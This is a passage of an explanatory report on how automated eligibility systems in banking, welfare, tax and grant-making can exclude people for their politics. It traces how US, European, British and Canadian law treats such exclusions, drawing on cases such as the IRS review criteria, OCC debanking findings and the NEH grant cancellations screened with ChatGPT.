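# Automated eligibility systems and discrimination by political viewpoint

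## How automated eligibility systems decide, and where politics can enter

An automated eligibility system is software that decides whether a person or organisation gets a service, benefit or permission, or strongly influences that decision. Banks use such systems to open and close accounts, welfare agencies to grant payments, tax authorities to sort applications for tax-exempt status, and online platforms to admit or suspend users. The usual aim is to prevent fraud, default or danger, but the systems can also exclude people for their politics, by design or by accident. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a political refusal from any other.

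Complaints come from both left and right. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), recounts in *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) that between 2010 and 2012 the IRS used names such as "Tea Party" and "Patriots" to select applicants for extra scrutiny. The review also examines other terms, including "Progressive" and "Occupy", that the IRS may have used in the same way. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes a report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The customers refused in the report's cases include a media company with conservative owners, a gun rights organisation and groups that support abortion rights. The OCC could not determine how common such refusals were.

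### One application from form to appeal

Suppose a small campaign group applies online for a bank account. The group enters its name, address, officers, purpose and expected payments, and the bank's software adds data the group did not supply, such as company records and credit files. The file may already contain political information, since the name of a campaign group often shows its cause. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that no organisation can record everything about an applicant, so it has to choose a few features, and that this choice can put some groups at a disadvantage.

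Next the software confirms the officers' identities and compares their names with watchlists, which often come from a data company. It may also run adverse media screening, an automated search of news and web pages for negative reports. It then applies the bank's own rules, such as requiring head-office approval for any arms maker, and finally calculates a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely the applicant is to cause loss, commit fraud or break rules.

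A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the cut-off at which the treatment changes. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 applicants would commit fraud, a given threshold might stop 80 of them along with 500 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Those 500 are false positives, people the system flags even though they lack the trait it looks for, and they make up 86% of everyone flagged. A higher threshold would spare many of them but let more fraudsters through.

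False positives are relevant to political discrimination because they can fall unevenly. A system with an acceptable overall error rate may still make most of its mistakes against one group. The best-known dispute of this kind is about race. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, and found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The tool's maker disputed that measure of fairness.

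*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method for finding bias in recruitment software and reports that a threshold that suited one set of data worked poorly on another. If the threshold is too aggressive, human reviewers get too many cases to handle, and if it is too permissive, the method misses harm.

In many systems, staff review flagged files, so the decision is only partly automated. Zuiderveen Borgesius sees many of the same risks in these decisions as in fully automated ones, because people tend to trust a computer's advice or use it to avoid responsibility, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who lacks time or context may approve whatever the software recommends.

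The campaign group now receives a notice of refusal, which may include a reason, a code, or neither. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations, in some circumstances, to disclose that they use automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information" about the logic. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), it remains debatable how far the regulation's article on automated decisions covers decisions made largely, but not solely, by software. If the group can appeal, the file goes back to a person, who can easily correct a mistaken name match but can hardly correct a faulty reason if nobody recorded it.

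An investigator who counts only refusals would miss applicants who are singled out or delayed but never refused. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) records that the IRS held certain applications for years. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, notes that the agency's list of suspect terms flagged 298 applicants and that staff asked applicants unnecessary questions, including some about donors.

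### Rules, lists, scores and language models

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as "refuse any company that earns more than a set share of its revenue from coal". Anyone who obtains the text can see what it forbids. With a list, the software only checks whether a name matches, and the reason for excluding that name came from whoever added it, perhaps years earlier and at another company.

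A statistical score usually comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Nobody writes the criterion down, and prejudice in past decisions can carry over into the score. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that, in the 1980s, based its admissions software on its own past decisions. The software disfavoured women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors had.

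A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a whole file and answer a question about it in ordinary words. An investigator can read the instruction given to the model but cannot easily tell how the model interpreted its words. An unusually full record of a language model's use comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship. In March 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, looked for NEH grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes what they did, is the challengers' own account, but it rests on spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

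One of the officials, Justin Fox, submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He required each answer to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox supplied no definition of DEI and testified that he did not know how the model applied the term. The answer was yes for a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans, and for an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers.

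The government later argued that any viewpoint-based sorting came from ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument in May 2026, finding that the officials had "selected the AI tool, formulated the prompt, and defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion", according to the SDNY Blog, which follows the federal court in Manhattan. PBS News reported that she called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination".

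### What counts as political viewpoint

Political viewpoint means a person's political opinions, party or cause, as distinct from their conduct or line of business. One way to test whether it affected a decision is to change only the opinion in the person's file and see whether the decision changes. This test is harder to apply in borderline cases.

A bank that refuses all gun dealers excludes a line of business, since it treats a dealer who votes for gun control the same as one who campaigns against it, but its motive may still be political. The OCC (2025) reported in its preliminary findings that at least two large banks had cited "polarizing" or "polarized" public opinion on gun rights as part of the basis for their firearms policies. Political and financial motives are even harder to separate when a bank refuses a coal company, because a lender may have ordinary doubts about whether a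 mine can repay. Yet one bank's business line justified its coal restrictions by "a high level of protest, headline and mission-related reputation risk", meaning the risk that a customer's public image will harm the bank.

US policy covers refusals of service over a customer's beliefs and over its business, but treats them separately. The White House's *Executive Order 14331* (2025) concerns debanking, which means closing, refusing or restricting a bank account or other financial service. It condemns refusals over political or religious belief and, as a separate item, refusals over lawful business that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". The OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), which binds the bank regulators themselves, also distinguishes protected speech from disfavoured business. Evidence that a bank refused coal companies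 is therefore not enough to show that it refused conservatives.

Donating to a party falls somewhere between holding an opinion and being a member. Several banks in the OCC's review restricted lending in support of political campaigns. Such a policy limits an activity if it applies to every party, but a bank that turned away only one party's donors would discriminate by viewpoint, even against a donor who gave to please an employer and didn't share the party's views. Similarly, the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) explains that Judge McMahon treated the cancellation of "Biden-era" grants as discrimination by "perceived political association", in addition to her finding on viewpoint. A scholar could have won a grant in 2022 without having any tie to President Biden.

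A rule that refuses everyone with a recent conviction, including a protester convicted of trespass, is based on conduct. It treats a climate activist who blocked a road the same as an anti-abortion activist who blocked a clinic. If staff start to overlook one of those convictions but not the other, the outcome depends on the applicant's viewpoint.

Political discrimination is hardest to distinguish from religious discrimination. A church charity that campaigns against abortion acts on both doctrine and politics, and a refusal may not show which one prompted it. The distinction matters legally because, as the executive order notes, religious discrimination in credit transactions violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

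### Six ways in, and the traces they leave

In law, direct discrimination (called disparate treatment in the US) means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. Whether political viewpoint is a protected trait depends on the country and the service.

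Viewpoint enters most plainly when a rule, list or prompt explicitly names a party or cause as a criterion. This is direct discrimination if the law protects viewpoint, and it leaves documents behind, but a written criterion does not prove that anyone used it. TIGTA counted 259 criteria that the IRS potentially used between 2004 and 2013 and examined 17 of them. The IRS could not identify which cases, if any, staff had selected using 16 of those 17. From other records, the auditors found 146 relevant cases with signs of political activity. They confirmed that staff had used the criteria to select 83 of these cases but could not confirm it for the other 63. IRS managers also objected that a term from a single training slide should not count as a criterion. An investigator therefore needs the list, the dates when it was in force, and a log that ties it to individual cases.

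Vague categories let staff make political judgments. One bank in the OCC's preliminary findings called for possible extra review of clients "subject to negative media and/or controversy", and another restricted activities that were lawful but contrary to its values. Neither policy names a party, so evidence of political discrimination has to come from emails, meeting notes and the pattern of exceptions. In the final report, Brown writes, a PNC employee described the media company's owners as holding views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase employees removed references to a conservative retailer's political orientation from internal records, so edit histories are also worth requesting. A hostile remark may not have affected the outcome, however. TD Bank raised concerns about an anti-immigration nonprofit's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did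 not qualify for the programme.

An organisation can also adopt another body's label without asking how that body arrived at it. Staff at the NEH had rated grants as high, medium or low for promoting DEI. Fox marked the grants they had flagged simply as "Yes", although, the plaintiffs argue, nobody in the agency's leadership had made a final determination. For the rest he pasted in ChatGPT's reasons, and the agency's acting chairman testified that he did not know who had drafted them. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) notes that the court released both the staff ratings and the later spreadsheet, so a reader can trace a label from one to the other. For a commercial watchlist, the equivalent evidence is the match log and the supplier's file on the person, but the bank may hold only the match log.

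A proxy is an input that stands in for a trait the system does not record, such as a donation that reveals a person's party. Executive Order 14331 alleges that after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, the federal government suggested that banks flag customers who dealt with the outdoor retailers Cabela's and Bass Pro Shop, or whose payments contained words such as "MAGA". The order cites no records for the claim. Dealing with those retailers would be a proxy for political views, while using the word "MAGA" is nearly an explicit criterion. A scoring model can also pick up a proxy without anyone intending it. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, a bank's model learns that people in one postcode often default, and the postcode happens to correlate with racial origin. A postcode could also correlate with how people vote. Deleting it may make the model less accurate, because it also helps predict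 repayment. No memo will record an unintended proxy, so an investigator needs the list of inputs, the training data and a statistical test of how well those inputs predict politics.

A neutral rule can have an unequal effect even if it uses no proxy for politics. If a bank refused every organisation less than two years old, it would have excluded new Tea Party groups in 2010 and new Occupy groups in 2012. An auditor could detect this effect only by comparing outcomes, which requires a political label for each applicant, meaning a record or estimate of their politics used only for the audit. Counting the applicants flagged is not enough. In July 2012 the IRS reviewed 199 applications it had held from one class of nonprofit and, judging by name alone, classed about three quarters as leaning conservative and fewer than ten as leaning liberal. Biased selection could have produced that tally,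 but so could a rise in applications from conservative groups, so the written selection criteria were stronger evidence than the tally.

Finally, officials can misuse a sound system against their critics. During the pandemic, China's health-code app restricted the movement of people who posed an infection risk by giving them a red code. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors who set out to protest alleged that their codes had turned red, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). Phoebe Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the disciplinary authority in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 people and punished five officials. Only 446 of the depositors were in the city, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone. An audit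 of the app's health rules would have found nothing wrong; the proof was that the rules could not have produced these results. In such a case, an investigator should ask for records showing who changed codes manually, when, and for whom.

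## Deciding whether the exclusion is unlawful in the United States

In the United States, a private company can often legally refuse a customer over politics, but a government agency that did the same would normally violate the Constitution. An investigator should therefore establish who made the decision before reading any statute. If a private company made it, the next questions are whether a law covering that service protects political viewpoint, whether the recent federal measures on banking apply, and whether the claimant must prove intent.

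### Is the decider the government?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against federal agencies, states, cities and public universities. Government discriminates by viewpoint when it treats people differently because of the opinions they express. For example, a city discriminates by viewpoint if it rents its hall to campaign groups except those that oppose abortion, but not if it closes the hall to all campaign groups. Courts almost never uphold viewpoint discrimination, except where the government is choosing its own message.

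Government may not deny a benefit, such as a grant or a permit, on a basis that infringes free speech, even if the person has no right to the benefit (*Perry v. Sindermann*, 1972). It can still decide what a programme pays for, so a fund for vaccine research may refuse an astronomer, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. For that reason, the Supreme Court in 2013 struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The cancelled NEH grants raised the same kind of issue, as do some challenges to visa decisions.

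Agencies often have several reasons for a refusal. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the claimant must show that protected speech was a motivating factor, but the government can win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. If an automated system made the decision and the agency kept the software and the file, an investigator can test that defence by removing the political criterion and running the case again.

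With narrow exceptions, private companies have no First Amendment duties towards their customers, however large the company or essential the service. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a private body counts as the government if it performs a function that only government has traditionally performed, if government compels its action, or if the two act jointly. Running a bank or a social network does not meet the first test. A government agency that buys eligibility software from a contractor and acts on the results is still making the decision itself.

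In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo had also sent banks and insurers letters urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by coercing firms to suppress the NRA's speech. A regulator may criticise the NRA and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten them. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), a law firm's guide for banks, reports that an appeals court nevertheless granted Vullo immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clearly established when she acted. The firm thinks the law is probably clearly established now.

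In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, so it never decided whether the officials had acted unlawfully. Although the plaintiffs had many emails between officials and platforms, they lacked proof that a particular official's demand had caused a particular restriction, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had started doing so earlier. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the harm was likely to recur.

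An investigator who finds a hostile email from an official should also document what power the official had over the company, what the official threatened or offered, and whether the company's policy changed afterwards. Even all this evidence usually supports a claim against the official, not against the bank or platform that gave in.

### Does any statute protect political viewpoint?

The main federal discrimination laws do not mention politics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act have similar lists. Federal civil service law does forbid discrimination by political affiliation, but it protects only federal employees and job applicants.

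The credit law covers only credit, so it does not apply when a bank refuses to open an ordinary deposit account, even for religious reasons. According to Spencer Fane, a right to banking services "exists nowhere in the Constitution or federal statute". To work around this, President Trump and related entities relied only on state law in two lawsuits against Capital One and JPMorgan Chase, including consumer protection statutes, breach of the account agreement and trade libel. Neither suit had produced a ruling on the merits when Spencer Fane wrote.

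The Justice Department faces the same difficulty. It reportedly sent subpoenas to large banks in June 2026 as part of a debanking investigation. Spencer Fane names the credit law, the Fair Housing Act and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act as possible grounds for enforcement. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. None of these laws would cover a refusal based purely on a customer's support for a party.

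Some local laws explicitly protect political affiliation or belief. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act protects "political affiliation" in employment, housing and public accommodations, which include banks. It defines the term as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so it may not cover a campaigner with no party. Seattle protects "political ideology", which includes beliefs unconnected to any party. California and New York limit when employers can punish workers for political activity, but those rules don't protect bank customers who are refused service.

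State "fair access" laws deal with banks directly. Spencer Fane counts three states that had enacted them, and the details differ enough to change the outcome of a case:

- Florida's law covers all services of financial institutions and protects political opinions, speech and affiliations. Institutions must attest each year, under penalty of perjury, that they comply.
- Tennessee's law protects the same political traits, but applies only to insurers and to financial institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, and it leaves out loans. A refused customer has 90 days to request written reasons, and the institution has 30 days to answer.
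- Idaho's law covers banks and payment processors above $100 billion. It targets "social credit" scoring tied to speech, religion or association, and gives the institution 14 days to explain a refusal on request.

Florida and Tennessee also protect a customer's business sector, and Idaho lists lawful firearms and fossil-fuel activity as well as abortion- and gender-related services. A gun dealer in these states may therefore have a claim without proving that the bank disliked the dealer's opinions. The right to written reasons also helps investigators, because it creates a record that the bank must later defend. However, the size threshold excludes most banks. The industry wants Congress to override state laws with a single national standard. One bill, the Fair Access to Banking Act, would require banks to assess each customer's risk individually and impartially. It was still in committee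 in both chambers at the time of Spencer Fane's survey.

Social networks have speech rights of their own, which limit a state's power to impose similar duties on them. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from suppressing posts because of viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might affect. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the ideological balance. This makes political moderation of a main feed very hard to prohibit. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and it left functions such as direct messages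 and payments for separate analysis. A payment company that closes an account is not obviously compiling anyone's speech, so it has a weaker defence under *Moody*.

### What the 2025 order and the 2026 rule changed

Executive Order 14331, issued in August 2025, makes political debanking contrary to federal policy but does not itself ban it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" to include worse terms as well as refusals. It directs regulators to look for such conduct and to punish it where it "violates applicable law", so a regulator that wants to fine a bank for refusing a customer over politics must still find a statute that the bank broke. The order gives three examples of applicable law: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and two statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices.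 Its provision on referrals to the Attorney General mentions only religion. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The rule that followed, in effect since 9 June 2026, binds regulators. Under it, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, may not criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk. They define this as any risk that a bank's conduct could hurt its public image for reasons not clearly and directly linked to the bank's finances or operations. They also may not require or encourage a bank to drop a customer, accept one or change a customer's terms because of the customer's political views or protected speech.

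The agencies prohibited such pressure over lawful but politically disfavoured business only where the business is the sole basis for it. For instance, an examiner may still warn a bank that it has lent too much to coal companies if the examiner is concerned about repayment. Sanctions and money-laundering law still apply, but examiners may not use them as a pretext.

The rule leaves banks free to choose their customers. Some commenters asked the OCC and FDIC to forbid banks from debanking people on their own initiative, or to require banks to report account closures or give written reasons. The agencies declined these requests as outside the scope of a rule that "only constrains agency action". An applicant whom a bank refuses today has no more right to an explanation under federal banking rules than one refused before June 2026.

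The OCC and FDIC supervise about 3,800 institutions. The Federal Reserve, which supervises other banks, proposed a parallel rule in February 2026, and Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) predicted that the final wording would be similar. Neither rule covers state regulators, such as the office Vullo led, so a complaint against them would still depend on the First Amendment.

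Critics object that a bad reputation can cause a bank to fail. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Comment on Proposed Rule*, cites the 2023 failures of Signature Bank and Credit Suisse. A review for the FDIC's inspector general had linked Signature's rapid expansion into digital assets to greater reputation risk, among other problems. The agencies replied that depositors fled the American banks that failed that year because they doubted the banks' finances, which examiners may still consider. They added that the OCC's reputation ratings did not help to predict failures once analysts accounted for its other ratings. That is reasonable evidence that a separate reputation rating adds little, but examiners could already have reflected a bank's scandals in the other ratings. The OCC also concedes that no such analysis could settle the matter.

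Public Citizen also argues that the agencies never showed that regulators were causing political debanking. The agencies' answer here is weaker: they cite congressional reports and say that the potential for misuse is reason enough to act. The OCC and FDIC do show that supervisors regularly raised reputation as a concern. Over about ten years, some 17% of the OCC's formal demands for correction listed it as a concern, though only about 1% listed it as the main one. The OCC also analyzed its examiners' texts with language software, which rated those that mentioned reputation as more subjective (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.28 for the rest). Subjective wording is not evidence of political bias, and neither finding shows how many customers lost accounts.

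Public Citizen's other main complaint is that the OCC itself now presses banks to serve industries that the administration favours. The agencies answer that the rule compels no bank to do anything, which is true, but the OCC can put pressure on banks in other ways. The OCC (2025) announced that it considers a bank's debanking record when it decides on licences and rates the bank's service to its community. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans, went further and ordered some 5,000 lenders to review past closures and denials for political or religious motives, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*.

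Regulators are now testing how far existing law applies to debanking. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that helping banks to debank customers might violate the law against unfair or deceptive practices. In October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) turned its attention to the nine largest national banks, after the OCC reported that they had maintained debanking policies (Compliance Week, *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*, 2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that the bureau may exceed its authority and break its promise to avoid "novel legal theories".

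The likeliest theory is that the exclusion is an "unfair" practice. Under President Biden, the CFPB argued that discrimination could be unfair in this sense even where no discrimination statute applied. Banks fought this, and a federal court in Texas rejected it in 2023. In *Facts Matter*, the Consumer Bankers Association accuses the bureau of having tried to rewrite discrimination law "by updating an examination manual". The FTC abandoned its own "unfair discrimination" claims in August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). A deception claim is more straightforward, because if a company promises customers that it ignores politics and then does not, the promise is false whatever the discrimination laws cover.

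### Can anyone challenge a neutral rule for its effects?

A claim of indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, usually has three steps. The claimant shows that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, the organisation justifies the practice as necessary, and the claimant may then show that a less harmful alternative would have worked. The claimant does not have to prove a motive, so this type of claim is well suited to scoring software.

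Federal agencies have almost stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, which challenge unintended discriminatory effects. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop enforcing rules against such effects, and the OCC dropped the issue from its fair-lending examinations that July. *CFPB Shifts Focus To Debanking, Intentional Discrimination* (Perera, 2025) reported that the CFPB had closed every open disparate-impact investigation by December. In June 2026, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its own disparate-impact rules, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The FTC followed in August and also loosened obligations it had imposed in earlier cases that relied on statistical evidence, including two against car dealers.

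The most important change for lending is the CFPB's revision of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and takes the position that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reasoned that the words "on the basis of" do not refer to an action's effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the changes. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

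Private claimants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, because neither the order nor the agencies can repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. A borrower can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit law.

The retreat from disparate impact matters less for political proxies than it first appears. Suppose a lender's model marks down people who shop at gun stores. If a manager chose that input to exclude conservatives, that is direct discrimination, even though it works through a proxy. But federal credit law would still not prohibit it, because the law does not protect political viewpoint. If the model found the pattern by itself, a disparate-impact claim based on politics would have failed even before 2025 for the same reason.

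Claimants lose an indirect way to challenge political discrimination. Black Americans vote mostly for Democrats, so a postcode score that penalised Democratic areas might have supported a claim of racial impact. A score that penalised donors to anti-abortion charities might have supported a claim of religious impact. Either claim could have forced the lender to disclose and justify its model. Because regulators no longer look for unequal effects, lenders also have less reason to run the tests that would reveal a political proxy.

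When a government agency decides eligibility, unequal effects on people with different political views do not by themselves violate the Constitution. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that a neutral law does not discriminate by content merely because it affects some speakers more. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, it held that officials discriminate intentionally when they act "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. An agency that learns that a criterion is a proxy for political views and keeps it for sound reasons has probably not discriminated intentionally, although keeping it without any reason would be evidence of intent. The District of Columbia is an exception because its Human Rights Act also prohibits practices that have a discriminatory effect, including effects based on political affiliation.

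### Deciders, laws and political coverage

| Decider | Law | Is politics covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | First Amendment | Yes, if the agency acted because of viewpoint |
| Official who pressures a private firm | First Amendment (*Vullo*) | Yes, if the official coerced the firm; persuasion is lawful |
| Lender | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No; religion is covered |
| Private employer or landlord | Title VII; Fair Housing Act | No, but some state and local laws cover it |
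| Bank, anywhere in the US | Executive Order 14331 | Contrary to federal policy, but customers cannot sue under the order |
| OCC or FDIC examiner | 2026 reputation-risk rule | Yes; the rule does not bind banks |
| Financial institution in Florida | State fair-access law | Yes, for all services |
| Insurer, or institution above $100 billion, in Tennessee | State fair-access law | Yes, except for loans |
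| Bank or payment processor above $100 billion in Idaho | State fair-access law | Partly: "social credit" scoring tied to speech or association |
| Employer, landlord or business in the District of Columbia | Human Rights Act | Party affiliation only, including indirect discrimination |
| Platform that curates a feed | First Amendment (*Moody*) | No; the platform's own speech rights protect its choices |

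## Deciding whether the exclusion is unlawful in Europe and elsewhere

Most US discrimination statutes don't cover politics, but many equality laws elsewhere do. The European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, Northern Irish law and most Canadian and Australian regional codes list political opinion or something close to it. Each of these laws has gaps. Some bind only governments, some cover only employment, and the EU's rule on bank accounts protects individuals but not organisations. European data protection law fills some of these gaps by restricting the use of information about a person's politics even where no equality law applies.

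### What European equality law covers

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "political or other opinion", but it applies only together with another Convention right. A welfare agency that withheld payments from members of one party would normally fall under it, because the European Court of Human Rights treats an entitlement to benefits as property, which the Convention protects. Article 14 also covers indirect discrimination. A separate protocol extends the ban to any legal right, but Britain, France and Germany have not ratified it. Claimants can also use other articles of the Convention. In 2020 a Dutch court relied on the right to private life to strike down SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

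The Convention binds states, so a customer cannot use it to sue a company directly. A state may still be liable if its law leaves people with no remedy against a company. The leading example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Redfearn v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Arthur Redfearn drove disabled passengers, most of them of Asian origin, in Bradford for Serco, a private contractor. In 2004 voters elected him as a councillor for the British National Party, which admitted only white members. Serco dismissed him, citing passengers' anxiety, the risk to its reputation and the possible loss of a council contract.

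Nobody had complained about Redfearn's work, and his supervisor, who was of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award as a "first-class employee". But he had worked for his employer for less than a year, which was too short a time to claim unfair dismissal. The law waived that waiting period for dismissals over race, sex or religion, but not over politics. He claimed race discrimination instead, and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim because his real complaint was of political discrimination, which British law did not cover.

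The Strasbourg court ruled by four votes to three that the UK had violated Redfearn's freedom of association, because no tribunal could weigh Serco's interests against his. It did not decide that Serco had to keep him. The judges were also struck that the complaints concerned problems that might arise, not anything he had done at work. The three dissenters thought Parliament could reasonably give race, sex and religion more protection than politics. The court left the discrimination complaint under Article 14 undecided. *Redfearn* therefore supports a right to independent review of a political dismissal, but is little help in deciding whether a bank must accept a party member as a customer. In 2013 Parliament abolished the waiting period for claims over political dismissals, but the change did not cover customers.

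Article 21 of the EU Charter also prohibits discrimination based on "political or any other opinion". It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The EU directives that bind private companies cover race, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and several apply only at work. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that "religion or belief" in the employment directive does not include political belief.

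Customers therefore depend mostly on national law. France and the Netherlands prohibit political discrimination in services. Germany's general equality act does not, and German courts have treated public and private banks differently. In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice held that a public savings bank could not close a political party's account on the ground that the party was hostile to the constitution if the Constitutional Court had not banned the party. In 2013 it held that a private bank may close a current account on notice without giving a reason.

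The main EU-wide exception is the Payment Accounts Directive of 2014. Article 15 forbids banks to discriminate against consumers legally resident in the EU on any Charter ground, including political opinion, when those consumers apply for or use a payment account. They also have a right to a basic account, with exceptions for cases such as money laundering. A bank that refuses to open one must give the specific reason in writing, unless disclosure would endanger national security or breach money-laundering rules. The directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside any trade or profession, so it does not protect parties, charities or newspapers. Britain kept the non-discrimination rule after leaving the EU.

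### Britain and Northern Ireland

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, does not list political beliefs or affiliations, as the trade union law firm Thompsons notes in *Political protection*. It does protect "philosophical belief", both at work and in services, and some political convictions qualify. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal ruled that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify and set out five conditions. The person must:

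- hold the belief genuinely;
- hold it as a belief, not merely as an opinion based on the information currently available.

The belief itself must:

- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- be cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with the fundamental rights of others.

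The judge suggested that support for a party might fail this test, while belief in a political doctrine, such as socialism or free-market capitalism, might pass. Later tribunals have taken the same approach and accepted left-wing democratic socialism and a belief in Scottish independence.

*Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) made the last condition much easier to meet. Maya Forstater, a researcher, lost work after saying that people cannot change their sex. The appeal tribunal held that her belief qualified and that the condition excludes only views akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. But in 2024 an appeal tribunal refused to protect a form of English nationalism that included hostility to Muslims. A claimant who votes Conservative or Labour would probably have to identify a deeper belief behind the vote and prove that the company acted because of that belief.

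In Northern Ireland, the Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 explicitly prohibits discrimination based on political opinion in employment and services. Employers there must also monitor the community background of their staff. The order does not protect opinions that accept violence for political ends connected with Northern Ireland.

*Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018) limits when a refusal of service counts as discrimination. A Belfast bakery refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no discrimination against the customer, because the bakers objected to the slogan and would have refused it to anyone. If a company would have refused the same service to a customer with other views, its objection may likewise be to what the customer asked it to produce rather than to the customer's views.

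### Canada and Australia

Seven of Canada's ten provinces protect political belief, opinion or conviction in some form: British Columbia, Manitoba, Quebec, New Brunswick, Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island, and Newfoundland and Labrador. Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan do not. Manitoba and Quebec extend the protection to services, while British Columbia protects political belief at work but not in services. Banks, however, fall under the federal Canadian Human Rights Act, which omits political belief. A Winnipeg credit union that refuses a customer for being a socialist may therefore break Manitoba's law, but a bank that does the same breaks neither that law nor the federal Act.

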